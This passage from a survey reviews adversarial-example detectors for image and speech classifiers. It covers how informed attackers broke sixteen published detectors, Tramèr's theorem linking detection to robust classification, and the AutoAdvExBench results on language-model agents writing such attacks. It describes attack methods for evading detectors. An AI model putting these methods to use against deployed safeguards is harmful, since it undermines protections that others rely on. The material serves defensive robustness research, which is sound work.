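Roth's detector shows that a more elaborate defence can be weaker. One version uses ten kinds of noise instead of one and needs thousands of runs of the network for each image. When the attacker only matched the logits of a clean image, the simple version caught 17% of attacks and the elaborate one caught 10%. Each extra kind of noise is another chance to flag a clean image, so the elaborate version needs looser thresholds to keep the same false-positive rate. When the attacker also averaged the attack over noise, detection fell to zero. Hosseini and colleagues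 had independently found a very similar attack in 2019.

For each class, the generative classifier of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma encodes the image with some randomness, reconstructs the image and the label from the code, and combines four terms into a score. A detector then rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms mattered. Attacking that term alone cut the classifier's accuracy below 5%. The detector caught just 10% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and 20% on MNIST, even though they were not designed to evade it. An attack that copied the internal features of a clean image from another class then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

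On MNIST, the best attacks on this classifier each worked about 90% of the time and failed otherwise because the system's random draws produced another answer. The same randomness made the system mislabel unaltered digits in 5% to 10% of runs. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the system made a mistake.

Yang's detector transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcription. The designers had tried three adaptive attacks, one of them close to the attack that later worked. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in these attacks because even those with no limit on the size of the change often failed. Their most important correction was to push the transcription of the first part towards the start of the attacker's chosen phrase, rather than towards the system's current transcription of the full recording.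 The median size of the largest change to a recording rose from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

Hu's detector accepts an image only if noise leaves its label unchanged and an attack can still change the label with a small perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues defeated it by constructing adversarial examples that met both conditions. The designers had assumed that no such examples existed. Tramèr and colleagues first made a high-confidence adversarial example, whose label stays the same under noise, and then searched along the line back to the original image for a point close enough to the decision boundary to meet the second condition as well.

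The detectors of Yin, Kolouri and Rohde held up best of the five, though their accuracy was only 11%. They were also the only ones with adversarial training as a central part of their design. The variant without a classifier, which never rejects, kept an accuracy of 37%, down from a claimed 55% and slightly below ordinary adversarial training. The remaining protection therefore probably came from the training rather than from the option to reject (see "Detectors trained or proved to withstand an informed attacker").

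### Four detectors that nobody had broken

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that had been published at leading security and machine-learning conferences and that no published attack had broken. They tested each on the dataset where it performed best and used targeted attacks with a randomly chosen wrong label, which are harder than attacks that accept any wrong label. The table shows the share of attempts that fooled both the classifier and the detector, using the better of their two attacks in each case. A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255.

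| Detector | Designers' result, budget 0.01 | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.01, 50% false positives | Budget 0.031, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
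| Steganalysis (SPAM features) | 3% | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

At the larger budget and a false-positive rate of 5%, every attack on every detector succeeded. Most still succeeded at a false-positive rate of 50%, which means rejecting half of all legitimate inputs.

The 54% and 62% for steganalysis are close to what guessing would achieve, because a detector that flags half of all inputs at random lets half of the attacks pass. Bryniarski and colleagues found it hard to push the score of an attacked image below that of its clean original, so the two ended up with nearly the same scores and the AUC was almost exactly 0.5.

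The results for DLA depended heavily on the attack. At the smaller budget, selective gradient descent succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal gradient descent only 37%. If the researchers had tried only the orthogonal version, DLA would have appeared to stop most attacks. Against honeypots, the orthogonal attack did better, succeeding 93% of the time at a 50% false positive rate, compared with about 50% for the selective one. The 17% of attempts that failed against DLA may therefore be due as much to weaknesses in the attacks as to the strength of the detector.

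Bryniarski and colleagues used the designers' code and models for three of the detectors. The honeypot and DLA designers confirmed that the resulting images evaded detection. The steganalysis detector was the modified version described earlier.

### Can AI agents do the same work?

All of these attacks took expert labour. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could write them. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a fixed budget. In the main test, a defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

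The benchmark has 51 implementations of published image defences, including several detectors, and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent that did best on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of them, along with 13 of the simplified ones. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified defences but fewer of the published ones, for which the paper gives a total of 6 in one place and 9 in another.

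Most failures came before the attack itself. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13, and a full iterative attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library. The agents failed because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version, so these failures are not evidence that the defences are robust.

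The results for individual detectors are also hard to interpret. Several agents reduced the accuracy of BAARD, a 2023 detector, from 94% to zero. The accuracy of MagNet, which both detects and restores, fell from 71% to 0.1%. But no agent met the benchmark's criterion for Hu's detector, where the best attack lowered accuracy from 49% to 36%, or for the honeypots, where accuracy stayed at 38%. Researchers had broken both designs years earlier. The honeypot classifier that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 87%, so the benchmark's copy is almost certainly a different system. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating success on the benchmark as a definitive break, because they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings.

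An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so an attacker can afford many failures. The models date from early 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the 21% figure is a poor guide to what an agent could do now.

### What the count supports

The sixteen detectors fall into five groups by what the informed attacker had to pay or failed to achieve:

| Outcome for the informed attacker | Detectors |
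|---|---|
| Detector already useless on CIFAR-10 against ordinary attacks | Hendrycks and Gimpel, Li (components), Feinman (density) |
| Perturbation up to about a third larger | Grosse, Gong, Metzen, Yang (speech) |
| Perturbation about five times as large on CIFAR-10 | Feinman (dropout) |
| Success on nearly every image within a standard or original budget | Roth, Li (generative), Hu, honeypots, DLA, Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, steganalysis |
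| Partial success within a standard budget | Yin |

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* also reported in 2018 that stronger attacks evade feature squeezing, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke another image detector in 2022. Designers of newer detectors attack older ones as baselines too (see "Detectors trained or proved to withstand an informed attacker"), although they benefit if the older ones fail.

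Sixteen defeats out of sixteen do not prove that every detector fails. Even if the sixteen were a random sample of all published detectors, which they are not, the result would be compatible with up to about 17% of detectors surviving, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.83^16 is about 0.05). Carlini and colleagues remark that academics rarely see breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published attacks tend to cover many defences at once. A failed attack on a single detector is even harder to publish. Nicholas Carlini also worked on all three re-evaluations, so they are independent of the detectors' designers but not of one another.

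Much of the field has never had such a test. While assembling their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found 211 papers that described distinct defences and came with code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the defences from only 46. They do not suggest that the other papers are wrong, but a detector that nobody else can run has no independent test results.

Some of the selection favours the detectors, because the 2020 and 2021 studies chose defences that had passed review at leading conferences. Most of those had already withstood some adaptive attack by their designers. There is little reason to expect less scrutinised detectors to be stronger.

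The evidence supports a success rate close to 100%, against designs like those tested, for an attacker who has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and adapts the attack to them. Seven of the sixteen detectors were tested at an L∞ budget of about 8/255, and against six of those seven the attack succeeded on at least 99% of images. The estimate does not extend to detectors with a mathematical guarantee, which none of the three studies included, and it is least reliable for detectors that were adversarially trained.

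There is less direct evidence on attackers who know the method but not the parameters, and it comes mainly from the 2017 study. For Grosse's detector, Metzen's detector and the dropout detector, between 84% and 98% of the images made to fool one copy also fooled another. Those copies were very similar, and a real attacker's substitute may not resemble the target as closely. The success rate of an attacker who is unaware of the detector varies with the detector, the dataset and the attack.

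## Why detection is nearly as hard as correct classification

The defeat of all sixteen detectors could mean that detection is hard in principle, or only that nobody has found the right score yet. Tramèr proved that anyone with a good detector can build a good classifier from it, given enough computing time, which favours the first explanation.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255 would be equivalent, apart from computing time, to a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted a claim of 90%. The detector's result looks easier to believe because detection has a reputation for being easy and there is no long-standing baseline to compare it with.

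### Building a classifier from a detector

Let d be any metric, such as L2 or L∞ distance, and let f_det be a classifier with a detector, so that its output is a label or ⊥. Suppose it has

R(f_det) = α and R_adv-det(f_det) = β at distance ε

The theorem is that there is a classifier f_clf, which never rejects, with

R(f_clf) ≤ α and R_adv(f_clf) ≤ β at distance ε/2

The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

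1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for x′.
3. If there is no such x′, the classifier returns a random label.

Suppose, for example, that every input is a single number. Clean inputs of class A are at 0 and those of class B are at 10. The detector returns "A" within 1 of 0, returns "B" within 1 of 10, and rejects everything else. With ε = 8, an attacker can move a clean A input as far as 8, but the "B" region starts at 9. The same holds in the other direction, so the detector is robust on both classes. The constructed classifier should therefore be robust at a distance of 4.

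| Input | Detector | Interval searched | Accepted inputs found | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "A" | none | – | "A" |
| 4 | ⊥ | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1, all "A" | "A" |
| 5 | ⊥ | 1 to 9 | 1 ("A") and 9 ("B") | either label |
| −6 | ⊥ | −10 to −2 | none | random label |

The input 4 is a clean A input moved by the maximum distance of 4, and the classifier labels it correctly. The inputs 5 and −6 are more than 4 from any clean input, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

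### Why the construction works

The proof shows that whenever the classifier fails on a clean input x with label y, the detector fails on x too. Suppose the classifier gives a wrong label ŷ to some x̂ within ε/2 of x. That label can have come about in three ways:

- **The detector itself returned ŷ for x̂.** Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector accepted an adversarial example within its own budget.
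- **The search returned ŷ from a nearby input x′.** By the triangle inequality, a detour through x̂ is at least as long as the direct route, so d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector therefore mislabels an input within ε of x.
- **The search found nothing and the random label was wrong.** The clean input x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, so the search would have found x if the detector accepted it. The detector must have rejected x, which counts as an error.

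The classifier's robust risk at ε/2 therefore cannot exceed the detector's robust risk with detection at ε. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high as the detector's, because it outputs the same label as the detector whenever the detector labels a clean input.

The last case depends on counting rejected clean inputs as errors. Otherwise the detector could reject everything, and the classifier would only guess.

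Error-correcting codes show the same relationship between detection and correction. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. If noise changes 000 to 001, the nearest valid message is still 000, so the receiver can correct the error. If noise flips two digits and produces 011, the receiver can tell that the message is invalid, but the nearest valid message is now 111. The code therefore detects up to two errors but can correct only one. In general, a code that detects 2t errors has valid messages more than 2t digits apart, so after t errors the original is still the nearest. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages, and the search for an accepted input corresponds to looking for the nearest valid message.

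### Building a detector from a classifier

Conversely, if a classifier has a robust risk of β at ε/2, there is a detector whose risk is at most β and whose robust risk with detection is at most β at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that gets a different label. If one exists, the detector rejects x̂; otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

Suppose the classifier is robust on a clean input x at ε/2. No input that close to x gets a different label, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose an attacker moves x to some x̂ within ε, and the detector returns a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is one of them, but it is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right. This is a contradiction, so the attack cannot exist.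 (L2 and L∞ always provide a midpoint, but some other metrics do not.)

Building a detector from a robust classifier lowers clean accuracy, because the detector rejects clean images that lie near a decision boundary. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. The detector built from it would have a robust accuracy with detection of about 75% at 16/255, but it would label only about 75% of clean images correctly, because it would reject the other 18% that the classifier gets right.

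A certified classifier gives a faster approximation. The detector tries to prove that the label is constant throughout the neighbourhood, instead of searching it, and rejects the input if the proof fails. The proof sometimes fails even when the label is constant, so this version rejects more clean inputs.

### Too slow to run, but no extra data

The constructed classifier is too slow to run on real images. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can move by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are up to 9^3072 images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Searching with gradient descent would be much faster, but it might miss the accepted images, in which case the classifier's output would be a guess.

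The construction needs no additional training data, however. It leaves the trained detector unchanged and adds only a search for each input. This matters because evidence suggests that data limits robustness more than computing power does. Tramèr cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, for a simple artificial task, a robust classifier needs more data than an ordinary one, however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but it is difficult to carry that robustness over to new images.

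If a detector's published result implies a slow classifier far better than any known one, either the detector's designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or their result is wrong. Tramèr compares this to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs that a mathematical proof is mistaken: the method would also prove something much stronger, which the authors never discuss.

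The test depends on the assumption that computation can't replace data, but later work suggests that it can, a little. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 300 million synthetic images, compared with at most 50 million in earlier work. Generative models produced these images, so the extra data came largely from computation. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 71% to 74%. They estimate that matching people would take about 10^30 operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Computation is such an inefficient substitute for data that the plausibility test remains mostly intact. These results concern computation during training, though, whereas the constructed classifier uses it on each new input.

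The theorem also extends proven limits on classifiers to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues showed that, for certain tasks, any classifier with a low enough clean error has a robust risk of at least β at some budget ε. A detector with the same clean error must have a robust risk with detection of at least β at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.) Limits that depend on computing time do not extend to detectors, because the constructed classifier may take unlimited time.

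### Fourteen detectors put to the test

Tramèr applied the test to fourteen published detectors. Many papers do not report a robust accuracy with detection, so he derived a lower limit from the rates that they do report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + R)

FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of attacks that the detector misses, and R is the classifier's error rate on clean inputs. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of at most 20% and a false-negative rate of at most 19% on CIFAR-10, with a clean error of 5%. The formula then gives at least 100% − (20% + 19% + 5%) = 56%. The sum can count the same image twice, so the reported results may imply a figure higher than 56%. The formula can't be applied to papers that report only an AUC, and he left those out.

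The table compares each result at ε with a strong classifier's accuracy at ε/2. Raghuram's detector and Ma and Liu's detector each appear twice because their designers tested them on two datasets.

| Detector | Dataset | Norm and ε | Detector's accuracy at ε | Classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | ≥ 98% | 94% |
| Ma (intrinsic dimensionality) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | ≥ 99% | 72% |
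| Raghuram | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | ≥ 74% | 0% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | ≥ 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | ≥ 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | ≥ 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | ≥ 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | ≥ 96% | 85% |
| **Roth** | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | ≥ 66% | 79% |
| Lee (Mahalanobis distance) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | ≥ 81% | 59% |
| Li (generative classifier) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 26/255 | ≥ 80% | 44% |
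| Xu (feature squeezing) | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | ≥ 67% | 54% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | ≥ 68% | 55% |
| **Jha** | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | ≥ 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | ≥ 76% | 30% |
| Hu | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | ≥ 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the fourteen detectors imply a classifier better than the one in the last column. The exceptions, in bold, are the detectors of Roth and Jha. The reported 75% for Miller and colleagues' detector at an L2 budget of 2.9 implies a classifier that achieves 75% at 1.45, where the best known one achieves 30%. The gaps vary a great deal, and those for Grosse, Feinman and Hu are small enough that a modest improvement in classifiers could close them.

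Raghuram and colleagues report a result that cannot be right. They allowed changes of up to 8.9 on MNIST, but the nearest digit of a different class is usually much closer than that, so an attacker can replace the image with a real example of another digit.

Most of these results come from attacks that ignored the detector. Some designers did test adaptive attacks, which were probably too weak.

The re-evaluations in the previous section covered seven of the fourteen detectors: those of Grosse, Feinman, Hendrycks and Gimpel, Roth, Li, Yin and Hu. An informed attacker got past all seven. The test would have flagged six of them but missed Roth's, whose reported accuracy was modest enough to be believable. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that a detector works. The test's false alarm rate is unknown, because nobody has shown that any of the fourteen detectors is sound.

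### Have better classifiers made the claims plausible?

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so some of the implied classifiers may no longer look extraordinary. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, so results at slightly different budgets can be compared.

On CIFAR-10, classifiers have still not reached the L∞ robust accuracy that the detection results imply. The detectors of Lee and Li imply 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255, while the best classifier in Bunzel's survey reaches only 75.28% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% at 2/255, and none of the survey's 98 L∞ models exceeds about 95.2% even on clean images. This last comparison is less decisive because those models are evaluated at 8/255, and a classifier trained for a smaller budget would probably do better on clean images.

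For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses a budget of 0.5, and the twenty classifiers it lists average 76.36% robust accuracy. The four L2 detectors in the table imply robust classifiers at budgets between 0.85 and 2.0. The classifier implied by Miller's detector would need to be about as accurate at 1.45 as the average listed classifier is at 0.5. RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, so it can't be used to check the results of Grosse and Ma.

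Results on ImageNet have changed much more. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a network with about a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. The network reaches a robust accuracy of 71.0% at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 70.4% at an L2 budget of 2. This exceeds the 67% at L2 0.5 that feature squeezing implies and the 68% at 1/255 that Ma and Liu's ImageNet result implies, but falls short of the 76% at 5/255 that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector would require. Wang and colleagues did not test 13/255, the budget for Hu's detector, but a robust accuracy of 7% at that budget no longer seems remarkable.

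A classifier trained on a thousand times as much data isn't a fair comparison, because the argument is about what the same data can support. But the ImageNet classifiers in the survey's last column, which date from 2019, were also weak. Wang and colleagues list an earlier network, trained on ImageNet alone, with 78.9% accuracy on clean images and 59.6% at 4/255. Its accuracy at 1/255 must lie between those figures and may well exceed 68%.

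Of the twelve suspicious detectors, feature squeezing is now clearly plausible by this test, Hu's detector probably is, and Ma and Liu's is plausible on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. This makes no difference for feature squeezing and Hu's detector, because stronger attacks have already evaded both.

Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images attacked at that budget, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looked like its original label. If no classifier, however slow, can exceed 90% at 8/255, then no detector can exceed 90% at 16/255.

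### Certified results agree

The accuracies in the survey come from attacks, so they may all be overestimates. Certified defences avoid this problem (see "Detectors trained or proved to withstand an informed attacker"). Tramèr compared the certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues with the certified classifier of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Classifier's budget | Certified accuracy |
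|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The figures are within two percentage points of each other, as they would be if detection at ε were exactly as hard as classification at ε/2. The theorem doesn't imply this agreement, though. Computation helps with certification, since anyone with unlimited time could certify a classifier by checking every image within the budget. A certified detector could therefore be much better than the best certified classifier without implying anything surprising. Two pairs of numbers from one detector and one classifier are encouraging but not strong evidence.

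### What the theorem leaves open

The CIFAR-10 classifier in the survey has a robust accuracy of 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. The slow detector built from it would have the same robust accuracy at twice the perturbation size. It would therefore have 85% at 4/255, six points more than the classifier, and 59% at 20/255, where the classifier would have less than 44%. Rejection therefore helps most against large perturbations, although this detector would also reject many clean images.

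No proof could remove the factor of two in general. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker with a budget of 5 can move either class to the input 5, so no classifier can label both correctly. A detector can reject that input, and the example's detector stays robust for any budget below 9.

The proof also requires the sizes of perturbations to obey the triangle inequality. The sizes of adversarial patches, which cover part of an image like a sticker, do not. If we measure a change by the width of the smallest square that covers it, placing one 5 × 5 patch in the top-left corner of a CIFAR-10 image and another in the bottom-right gives a combined change of width 32, while the triangle inequality would allow at most 10. The proof therefore does not show that a detector robust to any one patch yields a robust classifier. The same reasoning would still turn a detector robust to any two patches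 into a classifier robust to any one.

The largest gap is computation, because real detectors and classifiers both have to answer quickly, and a problem might have a fast detector but no fast robust classifier. Tramèr considers an efficient version of his construction implausible, at least with its current search. Researchers have constructed artificial problems where learning a robust classifier takes an unreasonable amount of time, but he doubts that photographs are like this, since people easily recognise slightly altered pictures. Cryptographic work on detecting and mitigating attacks examines the role of computation more closely (see "When rejecting and restoring lead to different results").

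The theorem concerns the worst possible perturbation, so it does not limit how well a detector can do against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or can't find that perturbation.

### Settings in which abstaining helps

Other theoretical work finds a large advantage for systems that can reject inputs, or "abstain", when the attacker is not limited to small changes.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any test inputs, including ones chosen by an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system. The training examples come from a distribution P. The system receives all the test inputs, without labels, before it has to answer (this is called transductive learning). It then labels some and abstains on the rest. It is guaranteed to mislabel few of the test inputs and to reject few inputs from P, but it may reject any number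 of the attacker's inputs.

The guarantee requires the correct labels to follow some rule from a class of bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that rules from the class can label in every possible combination. It is 2 for intervals on a line, where points inside the interval are positive. *Towards optimally abstaining* reports that, for two-label problems, the share of errors is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples, so quadrupling n halves the bound.

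The algorithm is fast only if another procedure can quickly find the rule in the class that best fits a set of examples. Training a neural network finds that rule only approximately.

The 2023 thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both abstention and access to the unlabelled test set. Suppose the task is to learn an interval, and all the training examples are positive and lie between 0 and 1. An attacker then sends the input 5. The intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 6 both fit the data but classify 5 differently. More examples between 0 and 1 won't decide between them, so the system has to be free to abstain.

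Now suppose the rule labels every number negative except possibly one secret number, which the attacker knows and sends repeatedly. A system that must fix its rejections in advance can't identify the secret number among the unseen ones, so it would have to reject them all, including nearly all clean inputs. A system that has the whole test set can reject the number that keeps coming up. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) likewise credits Goldwasser and colleagues with a proof that the unlabelled examples are necessary.

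None of this contradicts Tramèr. His proof needs a detector that gives a fixed answer for each input, so that the classifier can query it at neighbouring points, whereas a transductive system's answer depends on the other inputs in the set. Tramèr also treats the original image's label as correct, while Goldwasser and colleagues use whatever label the rule gives the altered input. *Towards optimally abstaining* develops its own algorithms, which may abstain on unusual test inputs instead of mislabelling them, but it does not claim that they resist small perturbations.

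*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) starts from the fact that a tiny change to an image can move its activations a long way. In its model, the attacker can move an input any distance in the network's feature space, but only within a randomly chosen subspace, such as a line in a random direction. Against any classifier that must always answer, this attack has a significant chance of success for at least one class. A simple method that can abstain is provably robust if the classes are far enough apart. It gives an input the label of its nearest training example, or abstains if that example is more than a set distance away.

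Suppose a three-dimensional feature space contains one training example from each of two classes, 10 units apart. If a flat boundary separates the classes, an attacker who can move along a random line will almost certainly be able to cross it. If the system instead abstains on any input more than 1 unit from every training example, the line must pass within 1 unit of the other class's example for the attack to succeed. The chance of that is about 0.5%, and it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. More training examples give the attacker more targets, but a smaller distance limit makes the system reject more clean inputs, so the limit has to suit the data.

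Tramèr's construction fails here because the classifier would have to search along the attacker's direction, which it isn't given. The experiments in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* certify the nearest-neighbour method on features from trained networks, but only against an attacker restricted to a random direction. An attacker who runs gradient descent on the pixels can instead look for a direction that leads to the other class.

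## Detectors trained or proved to withstand an informed attacker

Most detectors learn from attacks designed to fool only the classifier, or from no attacks at all, so their training data contain none of the images that an informed attacker will send. A defender can produce such images by attacking the classifier and detector together during training. The resulting detector is still tested only against particular attacks, and a better attack can defeat it. Certified detectors come with a proof instead, but so far the proofs cover fewer images.

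### Training a system on attacks against itself

Adversarial training of a rejecting system repeats three steps:

1. The defender attacks the current classifier and detector together, looking for images that get a wrong label and pass the detector.
2. The defender adjusts the system so that it either labels these images correctly or rejects them, and still labels clean images correctly.
3. The defender attacks the adjusted system, whose weaknesses may now lie elsewhere.

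The first step can use any of the joint attacks described earlier. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, for example, uses selective gradient descent. Each step of the attack requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training takes many times longer than usual.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, trained a classifier jointly with the region of inputs on which it should abstain. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, compared this method with the simpler approach of adversarially training a classifier and rejecting inputs when its confidence is low. Under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the joint method labelled 51.7% of the accepted images correctly and the simpler one 57.3%. Adversarial training with a confidence threshold is therefore the baseline for more elaborate designs.

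In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that two-class classifiers that can abstain face a trade-off between robustness and performance on clean inputs, whatever region the designer chooses for abstaining.

### Lower confidence for larger perturbations

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label with high confidence for any perturbation within a set budget. It sets no target for larger perturbations, and attacks just outside the budget often succeed. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT) teaches the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, so that a confidence threshold can reject attacks, including ones with larger perturbations than those used in training.

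The training attack looks for the perturbation δ that gives any wrong label the highest confidence. For the resulting image, the network has to learn these target probabilities:

target = λ · (all probability on the true label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for all classes)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10

With ten classes, the target probability for the true label is 100% for a clean image, 64% for a perturbation at 5% of the budget, 41% at 10% and about 10% at 50%. Half of each training batch consists of clean images.

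The next table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 when each system rejects at most 1% of the clean images it labels correctly. Under attack, the rate is the share of errors among images for which the attacker can find a version that the system accepts. Both systems were trained only on L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

| Attack | CCAT | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 15.5% |
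| L∞, 0.03 | 68.4% | 62.7% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| L2, 2 | 52.2% | 98.4% |
| L0 (few pixels, large changes) | 23.0% | 74.4% |

CCAT has higher clean accuracy and does better against kinds of attack not used in training. Against the attack used in training, it did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 but better on SVHN, where its error was 39.1% compared with 56.0%.

The 39.1% error rate on SVHN came from combining 84 runs of seven attacks, while the best single run reached 23.6%. Because separate runs succeeded on such different images, further attacks would probably succeed on more. Pang and colleagues found that CCAT's accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images fell from 51.7% under ordinary PGD to 34.2% under an attack that tries each wrong label separately. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* reports that another attack of this kind raised the error on SVHN to 54.7%, though that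 figure also counts rejected clean images as errors.

CCAT also rejects images that have hardly changed. The same paper reports that 99.3% of MNIST test digits had some perturbation of at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, that made the system reject them. This happens because CCAT is trained to give much lower confidence when a perturbation uses even a small fraction of the budget. An attacker who only wants to stop the service from answering could therefore do so easily.

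### Estimating the probability of the true label

An adversarially trained classifier labels many attacked images correctly, so there is no need to reject those. Pang and colleagues therefore try to reject the images that the classifier mislabels, attacked or not. Their ideal score is the probability that the classifier gives to the *true* label. If the top label has a probability above 1/2, this score is above 1/2 when that label is right and below 1/2 when it is wrong. With a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly labelled images, the ideal score raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 53.6% to 88.8% on the accepted images. Ordinary confidence raised it only to 57.2%.

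The true label is unknown in use, so a small additional network A estimates a correction to the classifier's top probability:

R(x) = p_top(x) · A(x)

Training adjusts A so that R matches the probability of the true label on attacked images. The ideal value of A is 1 when the classifier is right, and otherwise the true label's probability divided by the top probability, p_top. Pang and colleagues prove that if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and p_top exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), then R is above 1/2 for every correct prediction and below 1/2 for every wrong one. With ξ = 0.5, for example, A may be off by up to 0.25 and p_top must exceed about 0.67.

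The theorem assumes that A is accurate on the given input, and an informed attacker will look for an input where A is inaccurate. Nobody can check this assumption when the detector is in use, because the ideal value of A depends on the true label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only some inputs meet the conditions. In one of their tests, about half of the adversarial inputs did.

In practice, the extra score raised accuracy on accepted images under PGD at 8/255 only slightly, from 57.3% with ordinary confidence to 58.2%. Pang and colleagues also tried five adaptive objectives, with 500 steps and ten restarts each, and their method still beat the baselines. In a second test, the average L2 distance needed to fool the system rose from 0.87 to 3.28 when the attack also had to pass the detector. However, that test required R to exceed its median on the training images, a much stricter threshold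 than one that accepts 95% of correctly labelled images.

### Testing the neighbourhood before answering

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* describes consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which adds a test to an adversarially trained classifier. The system runs PGD on each incoming image, looking for a nearby image with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one:

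output f(x) if f(T(x)) = f(x), otherwise ⊥

T(x) is the image that PGD finds within a small radius of x. This is a fast, approximate version of the slow detector that Tramèr builds from a classifier.

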